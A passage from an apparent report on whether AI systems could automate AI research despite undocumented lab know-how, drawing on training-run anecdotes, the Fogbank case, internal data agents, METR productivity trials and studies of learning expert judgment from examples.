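The playbook gives less advice on which experiments are worth running. It advises engineers to skip a change that clearly won't help their particular use or improve the training itself. That rules out some bad ideas, but an engineer with forty plausible changes and enough computing power for five would still have to choose which to test. The playbook also calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and argues that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. Practice may teach these teams something no guide contains, but they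 also accumulate more code, logs and results, so we can't tell from their faster improvement how much of the benefit is in people's heads.

Practitioners are still turning such lore into teaching material. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about an hour for keeping a training run going until it finishes, including what breaks and how to restart automatically.

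### Retraining GPT-4 with ten people

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Sam Altman and three of the people behind GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people.

The "hundreds of people" also mentioned in the conversation worked on GPT-4.5, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations. GPT-4.5 is newer and much larger than the model that five to ten people could retrain, so the two numbers don't show that the same job went from needing hundreds of people to needing ten. The summary attributes the easier retraining to past experience and better systems, which have different implications for automation. Better systems are code, which an AI system in the lab could read and run. The experience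 might still belong to the five to ten people, whom OpenAI would presumably pick from among its best.

A fairer test would give OpenAI's code to ten good engineers from elsewhere, but nobody has published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from open projects. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could probably now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the methods of Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2 with more than 20 credited authors. It also estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating "extensively documented work". These are guesses by experienced people, and they assume capable engineers, though not ones who worked on the original project. They suggest that code and documentation capture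 much of the know-how once somebody has finished the job.

The GPT-4.5 team launched its training run with unresolved problems and worked on them during the run. One speaker in a conversation about the run compared judging its health from noisy measurements to reading tea leaves. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from that conversation, includes an exchange about how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine. The speaker who answered said about half the time, and added that a lower rate would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough.

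The team's hunches were also wrong about the most memorable bug. The run was crashing once every hundred to thousand steps, and the engineers had several faults to explain. When they voted on the likely causes, the right answer got the fewest votes. It was an error in a simple summing function in PyTorch, a public software library, which OpenAI's code used in an unusual way. Fixing it cured faults that had seemed unrelated. An AI system with the team's code and crash logs but not its instincts would have been no worse off here. But people tell this story because the answer was surprising, and ordinary correct guesses rarely get retold. Tests with planted or historical bugs give better evidence of how well AI systems find the causes of bugs.

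According to the conversation, OpenAI measures its models partly by how well they predict the company's internal code, which it knows is not in their training data. This gave OpenAI a reason to keep the code out of training, at least in 2025, though a model could still read the code while doing a task.

### Why things don't get written down

Failed trials are probably the largest gap in the written record. Ai2's team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints for Tülu 3 between July and November 2024, and hundreds of them came from experimental runs. The team kept enough data to plot every score over time, so some record of the failures exists. But hardly anyone would write up hundreds of disappointing runs, and settings and scores alone don't show what a run was meant to test or whether a bug spoiled it, as one did with OPT's optimizer. Many runs also came in the last few weeks, when people had the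 least time to explain them. Tietz-Sokolskaya and Walsh (2024) describe the same pressure at Remesh, a software start-up where writing code took priority over documentation.

People also make training decisions in conversation. Interconnects recommends that a small training team sit in one room because best practice changes so fast, and the advice is probably good. But a ten-minute argument across a desk may leave no record except a changed number in a configuration file. Interconnects also considers some hoarding of information inevitable because the best employees have so much know-how. Others can ask them about the argument as long as they stay and remember it. After that, it is lost unless it can be reconstructed from the results of the decision.

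Companies delete chat messages, sometimes on purpose, so chat does not fully solve this problem. In 2023 a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages for an antitrust case. Many of them had disappeared automatically after 24 hours. Companies' legal reasons to keep less text may conflict with their new interest in feeding it to AI systems.

In other cases labs leave out a detail because they don't know that it matters. Marin's code, which was public all along, shuffled the training data with a formula that took little compute, stepping through the documents at a fixed stride. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted and never went back, although the loss on held-out text stayed steady. The mix of data had not changed, though such a shift usually means that it has. The team had already begun to suspect the shuffle, and the shift disappeared when they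 switched to a better one and replaced some of the data.

*OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a tracker page from another Ai2 project, contains a similar discovery. One of two 7-billion-parameter runs had repeated brief loss spikes, but the team let it continue because it always recovered. The engineers later came to believe that an unlucky set of random starting values caused the spikes. If the team had saved the seed that generates those values, as training teams often do, it had the crucial detail on file before anyone had a reason to look at it.

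### Fogbank

In one famous manufacturing case, nobody had recognised the crucial detail. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it until the late 1980s and then closed the plant. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish one type of warhead and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year, and the agency spent $69 million fixing it.

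The problems described so far came from poor filing and retirement, and better records or a few interviews might have prevented them. Los Alamos National Laboratory described another problem in its own journal the same year. Engineers had reconstructed the process from the surviving records and seemed to have succeeded, but the new material had faults. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which the modern process removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered.

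The original success in making Fogbank depended on an impurity in the ingredients whose effect no one had discovered. People often cite the case as a lesson about the tacit knowledge of experienced workers, and the missing staff would certainly have helped with some of the delay, but they couldn't have explained the impurity. An apprentice who had worked beside them for years would have learned only to follow a process that happened to work. Collins's category of unrecognized knowledge fits this well, although it is odd to call it anybody's knowledge.

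This matters for the barrier argument because a condition nobody has noticed gives the human staff no advantage over an AI system. If a lab moves its training to new chips and the loss gets worse for a reason nobody understands, its engineers and its AI system both have to compare the old setup with the new one and experiment. This would usually be easier than it was for the Fogbank engineers, because the inputs to a training run are mostly files, and the lab may still have the old ones. The comparison becomes much harder if the lab has deleted an old copy of the data or updated a library without recording the version.

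### Sorting eight pieces of know-how

Most of these examples have a fairly clear place in the fourfold division.

| Piece of know-how | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's z-loss setting | Recorded | The configuration has the value, and the tracker report has the symptom and the test |
| Which machines in a cluster keep failing | Recorded | Diagnostic tests flag them, though the list is soon out of date |
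| Why Meta's team found some data "unsuitable" | Unwritten but sayable | Somebody made the judgment and could have explained it |
| Knowing whom to ask | Recorded, or unwritten but sayable | Code history shows who fixed what, and colleagues can fill in the rest |
| Whether a loss spike needs action | Learnable from examples | Trackers store many spikes and what happened after each |
| That a set of random starting values is unlucky | Learnable from examples | Comparing several runs can reveal it if the lab kept the seeds |
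| The sense that a result is too good | Learnable from examples, in part | Some of the checks are easy to state, but the first suspicion often isn't |
| When to risk a huge run on untested changes | Perhaps residue | Labs do this rarely, so they have few examples |

The sense that a result is too good is hard to classify as either tacit or merely unpublished knowledge. An early version of OPT's training data contained extra escape characters, which are marks such as backslashes that programs insert into text. They were easy to predict, so the loss fell although the model wasn't learning anything useful. An engineer can write down checks for this, such as comparing the loss with a forecast from smaller models or reading some of the data, but someone first has to suspect that a good result is wrong.

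Marin had the opposite experience. When test questions leaked into its training data, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on that test. The leaked questions were in a different format from the test's usual one, and training on them made the model handle the usual format badly. A program that looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed this. Both teams had a firm expectation about the result. A system could learn such expectations from thousands of logged scores. It would have more trouble learning when to be suspicious, because people write up the suspicions that uncovered a bug and forget the false alarms.

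A lot of the knowledge of whom to ask is easy to recover, even though it looks like the most human item in the table. If one engineer has fixed the data loader six times, the code history shows it. An AI system with access to the records would also need to ask less often. But the records won't show that a colleague gives better answers in person, or that an outside researcher would be happy to take a call. Some of this knowledge depends on being part of the group, and Collins's argument is strongest for that part.

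The last row is a guess. "Yolo runs" are big runs that gamble on a technical decision without full experimental support, and Interconnects calls managing them a coveted skill that labs guard closely. A lab has only a few large pretraining runs a year to learn it from. The people who are good at it might be able to explain much more than they have written down, in which case the skill would belong higher in the table.

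### Work through AI agents

Engineers at frontier labs now write much less of their code themselves. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production. It is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and programs generated some of the remaining code automatically. The company's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90 percent or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

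Engineers who work with AI agents have to put more into words. Someone who writes code alone can type it without writing down its purpose, but an agent needs at least some instruction. The agent's transcript also contains its failed attempts. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with two or three days for a person. The transcript would show which other settings Claude had ruled out, which an engineer might not have recorded.

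The same case shows that a transcript may contain little of the engineer's thinking. The engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. If they had a theory about the cause, or had noticed something similar a month earlier, they didn't need to mention it.

Transcripts of research sessions record more of the researchers' own decisions. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. They cut each session off just before the detour and asked models what to do next. This was possible only because the transcripts had preserved the situation, the researcher's choice and its consequences, all of which used to be lost when someone closed a terminal window. The transcripts did not necessarily preserve the reason for the choice. "Try a lower learning rate" reads the same whether it came from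 an hour of careful thought, a remark at lunch or a whim.

Transcripts may also become less informative about people as the agents improve. Corrections are among the most useful parts of a transcript because they show what the person noticed and the agent missed. Anthropic says its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. The judgments they still make are increasingly about which problems to work on and which results to trust, and people often make those judgments in meetings or before they open a session.

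Agents usually give a reason for a change, even when a busy engineer wouldn't have bothered. But a model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it had anything to do with the choice. Someone who reads the explanation a year later can check whether the change worked, but can't easily check whether the stated reason was the real one. People also invent reasons after the fact, though they write fewer of them down.

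Working through agents also changes what the staff know. One Anthropic employee said that work used to run on small favours, such as help with getting a script to run, and that Claude had replaced many of them. This improves the records, because questions that people once asked each other in person are now in transcripts. But those favours also taught people what their colleagues were good at. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If that becomes common, a lab won't be able to fill a gap in its records by asking the engineer who did the work. The transcript may be the only account, and a company that deletes old transcripts the way it deletes old chat will lose it.

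## How an AI system finds and uses a lab's internal records

Suppose a lab has kept its logs, chat and transcripts, and lets an AI system read them. The loss jumps at step 199,538, and someone asks the system how far to roll back. The useful facts may fill only three paragraphs in an archive of millions of pages. The system can search for them, read a large part of the archive at once, rely on notes from earlier tasks, or use a model that the lab has already trained on the records. These methods fail in different ways, and labs can combine them.

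### Four routes from record to use

To make an archive searchable, a program cuts it into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it too, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the model's prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It takes little compute because the model reads only a few pages, however large the archive is. New documents become available as soon as the program has processed them, and a person can check the passages used to produce an answer.

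However, the model sees only what the search returns. *AquiLLM* (Stark, Saikrishnan et al., 2026) describes an open-source system of this kind for research groups. In an earlier test, five astronomers rated 141 of its answers about a collection of 31 documents. The system did well when the evidence was in one place and worst when it had to compare several documents. It sometimes combined fragments into a conclusion that the sources didn't support. Choosing a rollback point depends largely on comparison, because an engineer would want to see every similar failure on the run, including those that a short rewind fixed.

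Reading a lot at once makes such comparisons easier. Some current models accept about a million tokens, and the 114-page logbook from Meta's OPT-175B run would probably take up less than a tenth of that. A model could read the whole logbook and connect a hardware fault on one page with a strange result forty pages later. But a frontier lab's whole archive won't fit, so something still has to select what goes in. Long inputs also use a lot of chip memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. Stark and colleagues had to plan for this memory use.

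More text can also make the answers worse. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that in her team's tests, an internal agent did better with a small amount of accurate, carefully chosen material than with a large dump. That agent ran on GPT-5.2, and newer models may cope better with clutter.

An agent doesn't retain what it found by searching and reading once a task ends, so many systems also have it save notes that later sessions can load or search. The K2 run shows how such a note could both help and mislead. The first cluster of failures ended only after a rewind of about 3,500 steps. An agent that had noted this might have escaped the second cluster without forty failed attempts, but it would have repeated about 3,000 steps more than the engineers eventually needed to. A note helps only if its generalisation holds, and it can go out of date without anybody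 noticing. Stark and colleagues give stale memories as one reason their system's memory is optional.

Finally, a lab can train the model itself on the records, adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts the lab's code, logs and messages. The model can then recall what it has learned without searching, and it may pick up patterns in people's decisions that no document states. But it may not learn a fact that appears only once, and it can't reliably name the page a fact came from. The lab also has to train it again when practices change. Access is harder to control, because a model trained on a restricted channel might repeat the contents to anyone who uses it. Once a model has trained on a lab's private code, the lab can no longer use that code to test it, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4.5 on its own code.

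### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that relies mainly on searching and keeping notes. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and many of their tables look alike but differ in, for example, whether they include people who use ChatGPT without logging in. An employee types a question in plain English, often in Slack, and the agent finds the right tables, writes and runs a database query, and tries again if the result looks wrong. Teams across the company use it, including Research.

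The agent draws on six layers of context.

| Layer | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, data types, which tables feed into which, and past queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns, with known pitfalls |
| Codex enrichment | What Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, learns from the code that produces a table |
| Institutional knowledge | Slack, Google Docs and Notion pages on launches, incidents, codenames and the definitions of key measures |
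| Memory | Corrections and discoveries saved from earlier conversations |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the data, for when the other layers are empty or out of date |

A daily job merges the first three layers and turns them into embeddings, and the agent retrieves the most relevant ones for each question. The layer drawn from documents and chat can prevent mistakes that people would make using the data alone. When somebody asked why the use of connectors (links between ChatGPT and other services) had dipped in December, the agent replied that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount. An analyst with only the table might have concluded that customers were losing interest. Training teams risk the same kind of mistake when a faulty measurement lowers a score.

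Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with a question about how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the previous 30 days. The agent took 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, because it could go to the correct tables, and was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. This is a single example about company data, chosen by the team that built the tool, and it doesn't measure how much memory would help with training a model.

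Another of the team's examples shows more about what records lack. The agent couldn't pick out the users in a particular experiment. To do so, it had to match an exact string defined in the experiment's gate, the code that decides who gets the new feature. It searched for something similar instead, until a correction saved in memory gave it the exact string. The string was in the code all along, but the agent lacked the information that this was the one to match. The team says that memory exists for details that are hard to infer from the other layers.

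The team's main lesson about records is that the code that produces a table determines what the table means. Column names and old queries show what a table looks like and how people have used it, but the code shows which events it counts, which it drops and how often it updates. The same applies to a training run's tracker, where two plots labelled "validation loss" may come from different held-out texts. The quickest way to find out is to read the program that computed them. Reading code is not always enough, however. To discover the test questions that leaked into Marin's training data, a system would have had to inspect the data itself.

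Anthropic has built a similar system. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, report that Claude answers the company's data questions with about 95 percent accuracy. They attribute this to maintained definitions, a suite of tests, and files that spell out the analysts' conventions, which somebody had to write down before Claude could follow them.

### When the fact is on file and the system misses it

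Most old records are little use, and some are wrong. Tang said that OpenAI's query history is mostly people glancing at the first ten rows of a table. Her team therefore marks certain dashboards and executive reports as the source of truth, because analysts had worked hard to get their numbers right, and gives everything else less weight. Training records need similar sorting. For example, an AI system that retrieved the OPT paper's sentence about SGD would also need Susan Zhang's talk to interpret it correctly. Preferring the newest document is a sensible default, but it would have given the wrong answer about Marin's leaked test questions, because the newest code was the fixed version.

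Private vocabulary also makes records harder to find. Marin's report on the loss that rose near the end of training is called "Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill". A search by meaning would probably find the report, because the text describes the symptom. A chat message that mentioned only "the Spoonbill fix" would be much harder to connect with a new run showing the same problem. This is one reason OpenAI's agent reads documents that explain internal codenames.

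The agent may also lack permission to read the records it needs. OpenAI's agent can query only the tables that the person asking is allowed to see. If it cannot access a table, it flags the problem or uses another dataset, which may differ in important ways. Labs have good reasons to restrict their most valuable training methods to a few people. An automated researcher with one engineer's permissions could not see anything hidden from that engineer, but giving it everybody's permissions would be a serious security risk.

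The hardest failure to fix occurs when the system doesn't know what to look for. Tang called finding the right table the biggest problem with her agent. It tended to settle on a plausible table and start the analysis, and it did better once the engineers told it to spend longer comparing candidates. That instruction helps when the system knows it needs a table. But a TEA laser builder who had the source laboratory's notebooks would never have searched them for the length of the capacitor's lead without knowing that the lead mattered.

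An AI system that finds the right records must still decide whether they are relevant. If it had retrieved everything Marin's engineers knew about QK-Norm, it would still have had to judge whether their run needed it, and might well have made the same mistake they did. Its one advantage would have been that it could easily repeat the search after each failed remedy.

### Asking the people who know

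Some of what the records lack is knowledge that people could explain but haven't written down, so the obvious way to get it is to ask them. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when a question is vague, and makes an assumption if nobody answers. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. That is harmless in a sales chart, but an assumption would be a poor substitute for an engineer's actual reason for excluding a dataset.

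*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious approach in 864 simulations of invented companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. The agent had to write a full description of a data table. At the start of each simulation, one employee knew what every column meant. Pieces of this knowledge then spread among colleagues like an infection, and each person became less likely to pass a piece on over time.

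The agent could see who reported to whom in the company, but not who was friends with whom. It began near the bottom of the hierarchy to avoid bothering managers. After each reply, it rewrote its description, scored and criticised the new version, and decided whether to ask the same person another question or move on. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent moved that colleague to the front of the queue.

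In 820 of the simulations, or 94.9 percent, the final description mentioned every column. Zuin and colleagues call this full-knowledge recall, but the agent had been given the column names at the start, so the figure is weak evidence of what it learned. The researchers also compared the descriptions with the originals. A language model judge gave the descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.65 for coherence. The descriptions scored 0.17 on a measure based on matching words, where a perfect match would score about 1, although a correct paraphrase can also score badly. The agent overrated its own work, and its average score for that work fell from 7.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when it could see the original description.

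More encouragingly, the agent's faithfulness across the simulations hardly depended on whether it reached the one employee who knew everything. In the companies of 200, it reached that person in only 14 percent of runs. Fragments from several people could replace the expert's knowledge. But collecting them took many conversations, about 36 on average in those companies, counting repeat visits, to document one table. A lab would soon stop using an agent that asked its engineers that many questions about every dataset.

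The employees in these simulations were also played by a small language model, GPT-4o mini, whose instructions contained the facts they were supposed to know. Everything the agent was looking for could therefore be put into words. The simulated employees hadn't forgotten why they made a choice two years earlier, and they didn't hold confident but false beliefs, like the laser builders' belief that electrodes needed precise machining. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work, and report early signs of better documentation.

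An agent would probably get better answers by asking engineers about decisions as they make them. When the K2 engineer chose step 196,000, an agent watching the run could have asked why not 198,000. Even a reply of "just a guess" would have been more useful to a later reader than an interview a year later. Labs already have agents that are in a position to ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that works in selected Slack channels, remembers relevant information from them, and can connect to a company's code and data. An internal version produces 65 percent of the Anthropic product team's code. According to Todorova's *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (2026), it can also follow a conversation and decide when to join in.

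Research groups outside the labs have a similar problem when students graduate and take their know-how with them. AquiLLM lets a group attach written instructions to a collection of documents, such as an onboarding guide or a checklist for processing telescope data, and the model reads them whenever someone opens a chat about that collection. The group still has to write the instructions. Stark and colleagues say they haven't yet tested the system on meeting minutes, Slack messages or code comments, which is where most of the informal knowledge would be.

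### What missing context cost experienced developers

An early trial of AI assistance on real code shows how missing context can make it less useful. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

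Several developers complained that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the project. One compared it to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. Another mentioned a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, and said such things were very hard to give the model as context. The developer explained the case to the researchers in a few sentences, so the knowledge could be put into words. But the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and a developer may not think of such a case until a model has deleted the line.

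Becker and colleagues list missing context as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, but they didn't measure how much it contributed. The others were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, and the AI's unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The researchers thought training a model on a project's own code might help, but didn't try it. Developers sometimes lacked context too. One developer's AI tool found a useful test function in the project that the developer hadn't known about.

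The 19 percent figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. METR (2026) estimated that the ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no change. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real savings were probably larger.

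Later evidence points to bigger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR suspects that some answers were too high, and the developers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-assessment by giving everyone the same task, making a training script run faster. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

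METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

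Anthropic's agents can read at least some of its code and chat, so whatever context they still lack has not prevented a substantial gain. How much of the gain depends on those records is unknown, because METR's studies compared models, or work with and without AI, and didn't vary what the AI could read. The fixed-task design could be adapted to measure this by giving all participants the same model but letting it read the lab's records for only half of them.

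## Learning unstated judgment from recorded decisions

A system may be able to learn know-how from records even when nobody can state it, because people leave an example of their judgment whenever they make a choice, and it can learn from examples without being given a rule. Even if the K2 engineer chose step 196,000 on a hunch that nobody could explain, the logs still hold the choice, the state of the run at the time, and what happened next.

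### Skill without stated rules

Strong players of the board game Go often feel that a move is right but can't explain why. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The training data didn't include explanations of what makes a move good, but the network learned to predict the player's next move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then improved AlphaGo by having it play against itself.

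Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. On Davies's account, a system tacitly knows a rule if some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the matching behaviour, even though the system stores no statement of the rule. This differs from explicit knowledge, where the system stores the rule and looks it up as a program looks up a database entry, and from mere conformity, where the system's behaviour happens to fit the rule.

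Budding illustrates the difference with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit equally well with the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils do, so its behaviour alone can't show which rule it uses. Experiments on the internals of language models provide evidence that they do more than conform to rules. In one, researchers found where a model represented the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed it from Paris to Berlin. The model's description of a walk to the tower then included passing the Brandenburg Gate. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding thinks that the design of current language models lets them do so, but calls the evidence preliminary.

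Davies's definition depends on how the system works inside, whether or not a person could put the rule into words. So Budding's argument doesn't show that a model can pick up an engineer's hunches, but it does help explain how learning from examples can go wrong. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses well in tests, but only because every horse picture in the collection carried a watermark. A system trained on a lab's rollbacks could likewise match the engineers' choices by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold for the next model.

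### What examples add to written criteria

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much a model can learn from people's judgments beyond what written criteria capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million judgments that people had already made about them. Some of the judgments are verdicts, such as a maintainer's decision to accept a change to a program. Others are experts' choices of a few winners from a large pool, and the rest are votes or citations from crowds. The team turned these data into 42 prediction tasks.

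For a typical task, the team built three models:

- The first uses only programs that check something definite, such as how many failing tests a code change fixes.
- The second adds criteria in plain language, such as whether the change has a single purpose. A language model applies them to each text.
- The third trains directly on the texts and people's judgments of them, and can also use the scores from the criteria.

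Automatic methods, most of them using language models, proposed the programs and criteria after studying examples. The team measured each model by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two gaps are then:

verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs)

articulability gap = AUC(trained on examples) − AUC(programs and criteria)

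Neither gap should be negative, because summarising evidence cannot add information about an outcome (the data-processing inequality). If a list of criteria comes from a set of examples, anything it implies about a new paper was already in the examples. Programs are a more restricted kind of text, so they can't carry more information than text in general. But the theorem only covers the information available, and a real model may fail to use it. When the team predicted which papers would be cited most for their venue and year, the first set of criteria lowered the score from 0.695 to 0.655.

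A longer search for criteria raised that score to 0.724, so the verifiability gap for citations is 0.724 − 0.695, or 0.029. The model trained on examples scored 0.888, which makes the articulability gap 0.164. That model beats guessing by 0.388, and the criteria account for 0.224 of this, or 58 percent. The other 42 percent is judgment that the model learned from examples but the criteria missed.

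| Judgment | Programs | With criteria | Trained on examples | Share the criteria capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer accepts a code change on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Asker accepts a mathematics answer | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| AI conference accepts a paper | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
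| Citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

The GitHub figures are provisional because the team trained the final model there with a different recipe. Even so, the criteria missed less in code and mathematics than in peer review. The team had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria captured about 85 percent of what the full model could predict about votes for jokes. People may therefore be poor judges of which skills can be put into words.

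The peer-review results are the most relevant here, since many of the papers came from AI conferences. They are open to doubt, though, because a model trained on examples can pick up features that predict success but have nothing to do with quality, such as a fashionable topic. For citations, the team removed from the model's score everything that 57 such features could predict. Its AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.773, leaving it about 0.05 ahead of the criteria the team had found. The team also estimates that criteria it hadn't found could add more than 0.05, so the whole gap could disappear under the least favourable assumptions about both the irrelevant features and the missing criteria. For conference acceptance, the irrelevant features alone predicted the decision better than the criteria did.

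That correction is deliberately harsh, because it also removes real quality that correlates with an irrelevant feature. Spangher and colleagues applied it to 13 tasks, and the trained model stayed ahead of the criteria on three. They regard the other ten as uninformative. People's actual choices provide some evidence that the gap is real. When the two models picked different papers from the same group, the trained model's pick had more citations 4.4 times as often as the other model's.

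The researchers tested other explanations for the gap, such as weak criteria or a weak model applying them, and found that these didn't account for it, but they say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced reviewer might have stated something the automatic search missed. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the criteria had overlooked, such as clear writing, a surprise at the end or a new idea. Novelty is easy to name, but it is hard to write a definition of it that someone who hasn't read the field could apply.

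### Explaining experts from their behaviour

A system that learns from examples may also be able to write down what it learned. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They used short exchanges between tutors and young pupils, each ending in the pupil's mistake, with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

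Cho's team gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced several guides, and a typical one had eight steps. GPT-4o then answered 122 mistakes it hadn't seen, with no guide, with the experts' guide and with the guides it had produced. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they were. Compared with no guide, the experts' guide raised the average score by 0.47 and GPT-4o's guides raised it by 0.72.

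The team also tested the guides on novices recruited online, keeping the answers of 456 of them, divided among five conditions. Novices with no guide scored 0.84 below the experts. Those with the experts' own guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the guide from the exchanges scored 0.09 above, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this. The two guides didn't differ significantly in usefulness in either test. The new guide's clearest advantage was in how caring the replies were, probably because its second step tells the tutor to acknowledge the pupil's effort. The experts' guide mentions encouragement only as one option in a long list. A page of general tips from a college tutoring centre did as well on the overall score, although replies written with it were less useful. Replies written with the new guide outscored the experts'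 own replies, which suggests that the scoring rewards a reassuring tone as well as expertise. However, experienced tutors' ratings agreed fairly well with the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement).

The method needed both enough examples and a capable model to read them. With one to three exchanges, the results were unstable and mostly no better than the experts' replies. With many more, they levelled off at a higher score. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not benefit from the exchanges, and it did better with the experts' guide than with its own.

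GPT-4o wrote the guide in English, so whatever it found could evidently be put into words. The experts had left it out or buried it. So a lab shouldn't assume that a decision can't be explained just because its engineers failed to explain it. A model that compared hundreds of their decisions might write a rule that the engineers would recognise and could then check. Spangher and colleagues looked for what remained after a model had tried to do this.

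### Predicting which research ideas will work

Choosing experiments is very different from tutoring, and the examples to learn from are past ideas and their results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for the same research goal and asked which had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool to search for related papers, it was right 77 percent of the time on 1,585 new pairs. At least one idea in each new pair had appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

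A comparison with 25 researchers is more striking but covers only 45 pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority view was right on 22, no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29. Using only the best specialist's judgment on each topic would have given 27. The specialists judged short summaries in about nine minutes each, so the result is weak evidence of how well they choose their own projects.

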